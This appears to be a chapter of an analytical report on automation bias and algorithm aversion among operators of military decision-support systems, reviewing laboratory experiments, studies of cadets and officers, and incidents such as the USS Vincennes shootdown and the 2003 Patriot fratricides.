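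## Why operators accept bad machine advice and reject good advice

Operators can follow wrong machine advice even when they have the right information in front of them. Suppose an air-defence console labels an airliner as a missile, and the operator approves fire although the same screen shows the aircraft climbing steadily. Following wrong advice is an error of commission. If the console fails to mark a real missile and the operator overlooks it because no alarm sounded, the operator has made an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias.

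Complacency means checking a machine too little because it seems to be working well. It causes no errors as long as the machine makes none, so it can go unnoticed for months. Some researchers treat it as separate from automation bias, while others use the two terms interchangeably. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting machine advice that is good enough to accept.

### The experiment with a faulty aid

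Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map never were.

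Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who watched the instruments without it missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events against 83.68 for those without it. They got about eleven more ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the events where the aid was wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless argued that the results should cause alarm about cockpit design. The aid is beneficial if every event matters equally, but it could do serious harm if the gains are in routine position reports and one of the added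 errors leads to the loss of an airliner.

The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, and the students using it were correct almost exactly as often, so adding a person to check the aid made almost no difference to the number of errors. The students avoided between five and six of its twelve errors, but they made about five of their own when its advice was correct.

### Why people defer

One proposed cause is that people save effort, because checking an instruction against a gauge takes work and following the instruction usually succeeds. But students with the aid found the task just as difficult as students without it and reported trying just as hard, so if they saved effort, they didn't notice. They were also no better at following the target with the joystick, so they didn't put any saved effort to use there.

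Another explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because they feel that someone or something else is also responsible. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. In the flight simulation, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility played a part, but the students answered after the flights, and some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

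Adding a second person may not restore responsibility that a machine has diluted. In a second experiment, 144 students flew the simulation with the aid, in equal numbers of one-person and two-person crews. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Telling students that they must verify every instruction didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Only explicit training about automation bias helped. It cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on errors of omission. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether a colleague with no other task would help. It does suggest that having a second busy officer countersign a target may not reduce errors.

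People may also defer to a machine because it is usually right, even if they don't overestimate its reliability. The aid announced 94 per cent of events. Students estimated the figure at about 81 per cent but still followed most of the aid's bad instructions.

### When better machines get less scrutiny

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how a machine's record affects the attention people give it. In their flight simulation, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. For some people the system caught a constant share of the faults, and for others the share alternated between high and low. People with the constant system noticed roughly a third of the faults it missed, compared with roughly four in five for people with the varying system. Complacency also depends partly on how busy people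 are, since those who had only the gauges to watch were very good at noticing the faults either system missed.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found a similar pattern across studies. People showed more automation bias when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. These comparisons involve how steady a system's accuracy is as well as how high it is, so they don't prove that every gain in accuracy reduces checking. But there is reason to expect this effect, because checking more accurate software turns up fewer mistakes. A person who checks software that errs once in ten cases finds several mistakes a day and learns that checking is useful. If the software errs once in a thousand cases, the same person may check for weeks and find nothing.

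More accurate software can make the combined result of software and user worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its users catch 60 per cent of them, which leaves 40. The developer then cuts the errors to 50, but the users relax and catch only 10 per cent, which leaves 45. Had the developer cut the errors to 20, the same relaxed users would have left 18. More accurate software therefore still helps unless users' checking declines enough to outweigh the improvement.

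### Why people reject a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people could earn more by relying on a statistical model, but many refused. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. One group began by making 15 forecasts and seeing how accurate they were. A second group saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, a third saw the accuracy of both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

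The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's when they made predictions about the business students, and 90 to 97 per cent more when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. In three of the four experiments that made this comparison, the difference was significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster.

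People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In all four experiments, seeing the model's results significantly lowered their confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one. Unrealistic expectations may contribute. In one experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed six. They also expected far too much of themselves, but they tended to think that people learn from mistakes better than models do, which would make a model's errors seem more permanent.

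*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Armed forces should be careful with this remedy. Letting officers adjust a damage estimate by a few per cent might persuade them to use the software, but it wouldn't make the estimate any better.

The experiments on bias and aversion seem to conflict, since students in one followed a faulty aid and forecasters in another rejected a good model. The most likely explanation is that the two groups differed in how easily they could see the errors. The students were busy in a simulator and received feedback on their performance only during practice, while the forecasters saw the right answer after every practice forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to accept algorithms more readily when they can't see the errors.

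Operators of military systems discover some of the systems' errors but not others. A radar crew soon finds out that a supposed missile was a flock of birds, and after enough false alarms it may start to ignore real warnings. A targeting staff may never find out that a building it approved as a target was a family home, so the error doesn't reduce its trust in the software.

### Newer systems and expert users

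*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total. Medicine was the most common subject. In one of the studies, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists interpreted mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

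People's stated opinions of a machine can be a poor guide to how they use it. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it came from AI, but still relied on it. A survey of attitudes to AI could therefore find plenty of scepticism among officers who approve nearly everything their software recommends. Studies of soldiers and cadets need to measure their decisions as well as their attitudes.

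Several studies found no general automation bias. In one of them, on employment decisions, people followed an algorithm's advice more readily when it matched their stereotypes about an ethnic minority. Kahn and colleagues rightly point out that an operator can be free of automation bias without being averse to machines. They also hold that high automation bias requires low aversion. But an analyst who already suspects a particular district might over-rely on the software by accepting a false alert there, then under-rely on it by dismissing a correct report that a house is empty.

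Developers often propose solving this problem with explanations, such as a heat map that highlights the part of an image that led to a classification. The review found that explanations make systems more acceptable to users but often don't improve users' decisions. In one study, heat maps helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the radiologists tended to look at the highlighted area and neglect the rest of the image.

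Buçinca and colleagues withheld the AI's recommendation until people had made their own decision, asked for it or waited. These people followed fewer wrong recommendations than people who simply received explanations, but they liked the system less. Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice were less influenced by wrong advice. However, they were less accurate overall than doctors who saw the advice first, and they sometimes kept their own wrong answers.

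Another study in the review found that people checked more thoroughly after learning what errors the AI could make, but not after a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Requiring an officer to sign for each target may therefore settle who is to blame without changing how carefully anyone checks.

### A thousand radar tracks

A worked example shows how much depends on the person who checks. Suppose that a radar follows 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. The software flags 95 per cent of the hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the others. On average, the results are:

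| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |

The software classifies 98 per cent of the tracks correctly. But only about a third of its 29 alerts are right, because hostile tracks are so rare that the small share of harmless tracks it wrongly flags outnumbers them. An operator who knows only that the system is "98 per cent accurate" may think that an alert is almost certainly a real attack.

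A reviewer now examines each alert. The first three reviewers in the next table keep every true alert and differ only in how many false ones they catch. The fourth no longer trusts the system and dismisses half of its alerts regardless of the evidence.

| Reviewer | False alerts that remain | Hostile tracks still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 9.5 |
| Catches 10 per cent of false alerts | 18 | 9.5 |
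| Catches 60 per cent of false alerts | 8 | 9.5 |
| Dismisses half of all alerts | 10 | 5 |

All four arrangements have a human in the loop. The reviewer who catches 10 per cent makes almost no difference to the force compared with no review. The averse reviewer removes nearly as many false alerts as the careful one, but also rejects about half of the real warnings.

The check is useful only to the extent that it is independent. Reviewers who see only the software's label cannot tell a false alert from a true one. A second careful reviewer who uses separate evidence and also catches 60 per cent of false alerts would reduce the 8 remaining to about 3, but one who simply trusts the first reviewer's approval would catch none of them.

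Reviewing alerts also doesn't catch the hostile tracks that the software fails to flag, about one in every 2,000 tracks here. Somebody has to search the unflagged tracks for them, and people are not good at this. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which users found it harder to notice a target that an AI had missed than to notice a false alarm.

### Calibrated trust

Trust in a system is calibrated when reliance on it matches how reliable it is in the current conditions, not just on average. Suppose that two in three alerts are right in clear conditions, but only one in ten is right when an enemy is jamming the radar. An operator who always assumes an alert has a one-in-three chance of being right will trust alerts too little in clear conditions and far too much under jamming.

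In another study from the review, Duan and colleagues found that users tend to transfer what they have learned about one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. A crew that trusts one version of its software may extend that trust to an update that has never been used against the same enemy.

Operators who know how reliable a system is may still rely on it too much or too little. The students in the flight simulation underestimated their aid's reliability yet followed it too often, so correcting their estimate might have led them to follow it even more often. Operators also need a way to tell whether a particular piece of advice is good, and enough time to do so.

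### Is "bias" the right word?

Someone could object that relying on a good tool is reasonable, and that an occasional mistake is the price of using it. There is a lot to this. People have limited attention, and checking everything would take it away from other work. A check is worth making only if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* is the harm this would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking, including delay. As software improves, *p* falls, so people should sometimes check less. If the reviewer sees only what the software saw, *d* is close to zero, and the fault lies with whoever designed a pointless check.

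But the formula also shows why the same reliance can be sensible in a simulator and reckless in a targeting cell. If an error could kill a family, *H* is so large that a few minutes of checking are worthwhile even when the software is rarely wrong. If a missile is seconds away from a ship, however, checking may lead to more deaths than it prevents, and accepting the advice unchecked may be the best choice.

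*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates two kinds of over-reliance that deserve different criticism. In weak automation bias, people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that is easily available, which resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway, which can still be reasonable if the machine is more reliable than that evidence. This doesn't excuse the students in the simulation, who knew that the gauges were always right. But their button presses don't show whether they saw the gauges and disregarded them or never looked.

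Automation bias is much harder to establish outside the laboratory. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this duty will be hard to enforce, partly because nobody may know what the correct, unbiased decision would have been. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, but armed forces have the same difficulty. An officer who approves a wrong target may have been careless or may have judged reasonably from misleading evidence. Commanders could learn more by planting known errors in training lists, as the experimenters did, and counting how many their officers catch.

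## Experiments on military users of machine advice

Most experiments on automation bias have tested students, doctors or the general public. The few groups of soldiers and future officers tested so far have deferred to machines less than many critics of military AI expect. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, expressed to Democracy Now! the common fear that a human under the time pressures of war "is just approving decisions by an AI". The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that academics have repeated this assumption so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true.

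### Identifying aircraft

The largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), gave a military task to 1,000 civilian adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used a guide to the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

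After practicing on five pictures with feedback, each person had a few seconds to identify the aircraft in each of ten more pictures, where parts of it were obscured. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The experimenters said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They also decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

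Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results matched this expectation. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little background relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background.

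The "background" score, however, combined knowledge of AI with familiarity and experience, and knowledge counted for only a fifth of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The people at the top of the curve were therefore mostly those who had heard about AI and used it a lot, so an armed force can't conclude from this result that a technical course would cure over-reliance.

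Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that military personnel would perform this task differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main results come from the five easier pictures, in which participants could check all three features themselves.

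| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates in the last row are about twice those in the second because they cover only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent in the second row are shares of all trials, and the advice was wrong in about half of them. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of their 516 trials gives 7.8 per cent, and the same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0 per cent. The rates in the last row come from a regression on the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, background in AI, trust in AI and accuracy in practice.

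The regression's figures are more useful because a commander wants to know how often people will follow the software when it is wrong. The cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and the civilians nearly one time in five. The cadets' figure is imprecise because it is based on only 20 errors, but its 95 per cent confidence interval, 4.4 to 12.1 per cent, is still below the civilians' interval of 15.0 to 21.3 per cent.

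Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. The evidence for this is much weaker. About half the advice was right, so if all 229 failures to switch were rejections, cadets rejected correct advice about nine times in ten. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice would usually have matched their own answers.

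Kahn and colleagues describe selecting cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and AI advice on 44 per cent of these would give about 520 trials in total, almost exactly the number in the table. The count therefore seems to include cases of agreement, which would make the 45 per cent weak evidence of aversion. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the AI.

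The civilians identified only 52 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice, especially from a system they believe engineers have tested extensively. The groups still differ after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of someone's skill or effort.

### Whether training explains the cadets' result

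Michael Horowitz, a co-author and former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the West Point study suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel. That is plausible, since explicit training about the bias reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed in Skitka's flight simulation. But the West Point study didn't give training to some cadets and withhold it from others, so it can't separate the effect of training from the other differences between cadets and civilians.

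The cadets differed from the civilians in many such ways. The academy had selected the cadets, who all came from one country's army. Of the cadets, 72 per cent were male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025. That is true, but cadets who had seen chatbots make mistakes might have been warier of an AI's recommendation.

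The cadets also scored higher on background in AI, but that score didn't predict who followed wrong advice after the regression controlled for the other factors. This counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected them, although a regression that fits only a steady rise or fall could miss a curve like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is usually sensible to give more weight to a well-tested system. But in the experiment, the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which a company could also make about a poor product.

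The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission. When participants received no recommendation, they had no opportunity to revise their answer.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys suggest that people in the armed forces are interested in AI but cautious about it. In Kahn and colleagues' survey, net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans (the share who agreed minus the share who disagreed) was −6.9 points among cadets and +26.6 among civilians. Yet the cadets were more likely than the civilians both to find AI exciting and to worry about its dangers.

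Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, used a conjoint experiment to study American officers' attitudes. Participants in such an experiment judge hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects their answers. This helps distinguish which features matter most, since people who are asked directly may say that every safeguard matters. Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports that officers' willingness to work with the systems depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. An officer might therefore accept a system for one mission and refuse it for another, or accept it only with closer human supervision.

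Earlier work by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that trust also depends on the danger to friendly troops. In their 2017 account, soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Some drone operators disputed this finding.

These surveys are useful for judging which systems officers would be willing to adopt, but they are weak evidence of how carefully officers will check the systems' advice. The radiologists, for example, relied on AI advice even though they rated it as inferior.

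### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to the decisions that worry critics. The study, by Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler, appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and asked participants whether they would approve strikes. Some participants received intelligence from the system, and others from human intelligence officers.

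The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* sets out the plan for the project, which predicted that officers might either defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because nobody could hold software to account. The results were closer to the second prediction. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people, especially when they expected a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the basis for the recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study.

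The result counts against some ethicists' view that officers use software as a moral buffer, leaving decisions to a machine to protect themselves from guilt if something goes wrong. If that view were right, the software's advice should be most attractive when a strike is likely to kill civilians, but the participants were most reluctant to use it in those cases. However, the participants had no real deaths to feel guilty about.

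The experiment compares two sources of advice, so it doesn't rule out rubber-stamping. In an invented example, officers approve 90 per cent of bad targets when a human analyst recommends them and 80 per cent when software does. A researcher would find no automation bias, because the officers are warier of the software, but they still approve most of its bad targets. A test for rubber-stamping would measure how much less often people approve bad recommendations than good ones, whether the advice comes from a human or software.

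Lower approval may also be correct, and it need not reflect algorithm aversion. If some of the proposed strikes would have caused excessive civilian harm, participants were right to refuse them and wrong to approve them because they trusted the human analysts. The effect of the extra information is hard to interpret for the same reason. It made people treat the two sources alike, and the researchers found that it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but equal approval rates don't show that people chose the right targets.

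### Shooting with labels on the screen

An Australian team tested decisions that did have a right answer. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched filmed scenes and used a mouse to aim and shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

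Each trainee saw twelve clips of about 20 seconds, each showing one of two scenes. In one, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels like those from software that recognises objects in video, which were sometimes wrong. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the trainee shot an armed person or spared an unarmed one.

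In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that the labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. They suspected that the first 54 trainees had seen the weapons too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred the footage for a second round with 27 new trainees. The labels still had no significant effect.

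Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and that a warning beforehand about inaccurate labels may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. This fits the scene with the gun and the phone, in which trainees in the first round were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The cabin scene is more troubling. The published coefficients imply that, in the clear footage, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 30 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

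A correct label did not help there. By the same calculation, trainees spared the person with the camera 29 per cent of the time with a correct label, 27 per cent with a wrong one and 32 per cent with none. They may have fired before the camera was fully visible, or thought the person raising it was taking aim. In either case, the trainees were wrong to be confident in their own eyes, and ignoring the software did not keep them from killing an unarmed person.

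The study was too small to show that labels have no effect. The blurred round produced only 162 decisions for each scene, and even the clear round could have missed a change of several percentage points. The trainees had also had little chance to learn when to trust such labels. Only ten of the 81 had operated a remote weapon and only four had combat experience, though 68 had played shooting games.

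### Why the results differ from the fear

The aircraft task required participants to give their own answer before seeing any advice. Buçinca and colleagues found that this order reduces reliance on wrong recommendations, so the cadets' low error rate may be partly due to the task's design. Many targeting staff would see the software's recommendation first, and some would never form a judgement without it.

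The participants could also check some of the evidence themselves, such as the aircraft's wings or the stranger's hands. But an officer who approves a building from a ranked list may see only a summary of intercepted calls, which the same software may have selected. Even a sceptical officer would then have little evidence to weigh against the recommendation.

The advice was wrong unusually often. An AI that is right half the time is useless for telling friend from enemy, and no armed force would knowingly buy one. More accurate software could make users complacent, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found with automation whose reliability stayed constant. But complacency takes time to develop, and the cadets saw only ten aircraft.

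A war can involve many more decisions than an experiment. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer reviewing those 50 would make more decisions in one morning than an Australian trainee made in the whole experiment. After a month, the officer would be tired and would probably have seen the software be right hundreds of times.

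None of these experiments put the participants under a commander who wanted more targets. A cadet who rejected a recommendation lost nothing by it, while an officer in a war may have to explain each refusal to a superior. Kahn and colleagues recognise this limit. If standing procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and a test of individual psychology won't detect it. People who hesitate over one strike in an experiment may also stop hesitating when hundreds are waiting, so press reports that Israeli officers approved some of Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds could be accurate without contradicting *Black Box Warfare*.

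Participants also knew that researchers were studying them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the Israeli study, wondered whether this affected how they acted. It might well have, since anyone shown a replica of a controversial targeting system could guess that the researchers were interested in civilian deaths and that approving a strike too readily would look bad.

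Some differences between the experiments and real targeting may make the experiments overstate deference to machines. Participants who face no consequences may click through a survey carelessly, while an officer who could kill a family has a strong reason to check. Real targeting staff also work with lawyers and experienced analysts who can challenge a recommendation. The experiments give good reason to doubt that soldiers automatically defer to anything called AI. They provide much less evidence about a tired officer with a long queue and software that is nearly always right, the case Khlaaf and other critics have in mind.

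### What a decisive study would need

A stronger study would test serving targeting staff in their normal teams for several days, with software that was right about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers would plant the wrong recommendations so that they knew which targets the staff should reject. They would also include threats that the software failed to flag, to test for errors of omission.

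Some teams would receive the recommendations from software, and others would receive identical ones from human analysts. The researchers would also vary the number of targets per day and whether the commander demanded a minimum number of approvals. They would record which evidence participants opened, how long they spent on it and what they decided. Participants would have to agree beforehand that the exercise might conceal something from them, but they would not know that some of the targets were deliberately wrong.

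This design could separate automation bias from the effects of workload. If staff approved more bad targets as the number of targets rose, and the increase was the same whether software or human analysts recommended them, the main problem would be workload. Limiting the number of targets would then help more than a course on AI. If approvals of bad targets rose only when software made the recommendations, automation bias would be the better explanation.

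Such a study would need many officers if the advice were realistically accurate, because the staff would rarely see an error. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between two groups, one that approves 20 per cent of the bad targets and one that approves 30 per cent. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting it requires about 290 bad targets in each group. If only 5 per cent of the recommendations are bad, each group has to review 5,800. With each officer reviewing 50 a day for four days, the two groups would need 58 officers in total. The true number would be higher, since decisions by the same officer tend to resemble each other. Making half the advice wrong, as in the aircraft task, greatly reduces the number of reviews needed, but it removes the long run of correct answers that might make people complacent.

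Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes four days of simulated operations in which software developed under the Maven Smart System gave targeting teams live recommendations. The US Air Force wanted to speed up decisions and reduce the mental load on its staff. A similar exercise could also measure how well people check the software if it included planted errors and a comparison group.

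The Air Force has also compared six AI tools with human planners. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in January that none of the six was ready for operational use and that the task tested, generating courses of action, was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Such a comparison can show whether people or software produce better plans, but researchers would also need to test the two working together to find out whether people improve the software's plans or merely approve them.

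Even in a well-designed exercise, researchers can't ethically recreate fear, grief and hatred of the enemy at wartime strength. These feelings may affect decisions a good deal. According to another reader's notes under Schneier's post, participants in the Israeli study who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. To study such feelings at full strength, researchers would need records from real operations, including how long officers spent on each recommendation, what evidence they opened, which targets they refused and what investigators later found at the site.

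## Human judgement in actual engagements, 1988 to 2026

Armed forces rarely publish detailed records of how their people and machines reached a decision to fire. The cruiser USS Vincennes is an exception, because its computers recorded the data they held and many of the buttons its operators pressed. The public record of later cases is thinner. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings on that year's strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

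### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes before the ship shot the airliner down.

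The ship's Aegis system, a network of radar, computers and displays, tracked the airliner accurately. The system's recordings show that the aircraft was climbing the whole time and had reached almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. They also show its transponder sending a civilian-type code, though this didn't prove the flight was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft used such codes too. Aegis never labelled the aircraft an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the system could not identify types of aircraft.

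A separate transponder read-out misled the crew. It picked up replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as an aircraft moved. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the read-out remained set to the area near the airport. It briefly showed a military code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

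The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and most of the control room came to believe it. They had reason to, since Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing.

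The crew warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no reply. Rogers had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away, but held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat, and two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing everyone aboard. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members had judged that the aircraft was a civilian flight. The frigate's captain thought it was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to the Sides.

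According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, instead found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Medical officers suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting new information to an expected story. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the falling range and others mistaken it for the altitude. Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft was at that height only after the missiles had hit it.

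Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. He faulted the air-warfare officer for passing it to Rogers without glancing at the console in front of him. The officer explained that he had been reacting to people he knew to be reliable. Crowe thought the report probably did not decide the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings would have looked hostile anyway.

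Writers on automation draw opposite lessons from the Vincennes. Some cite it as a case of trusting a machine, while Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The investigation doesn't support the second reading, because Aegis had correct data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and nothing shows that the crew noticed the climbing altitude and disbelieved it. The first reading has slightly more support, because the supervisor took the military code at face value. But the report that the aircraft was descending came from a person, so the officers who accepted it were trusting a colleague rather than a machine.

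The evidence fits the explanation that a crew under fire failed to read correct data on equipment that made the data easy to miss. The large screens Rogers used couldn't show altitude, which appeared only on a smaller display. Fogarty recommended reconsidering that design and making the transponder read-out follow the selected aircraft automatically. A system can therefore contribute to a disaster even when it works as designed. However, these findings come from the US military's investigation of itself, which was conducted without the airliner's flight recorders.

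### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the Patriot system gave its crew false information. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the rules let crews shoot at those in self-defence. In the F/A-18 incident, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track.

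In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts that engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, among aircraft that are harder to classify, so the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. The Army grew confident in the mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It then reduced its crews' training and experience, even though Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper about relying on automation in this way.

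A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an attack. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for the missile and found the F/A-18.

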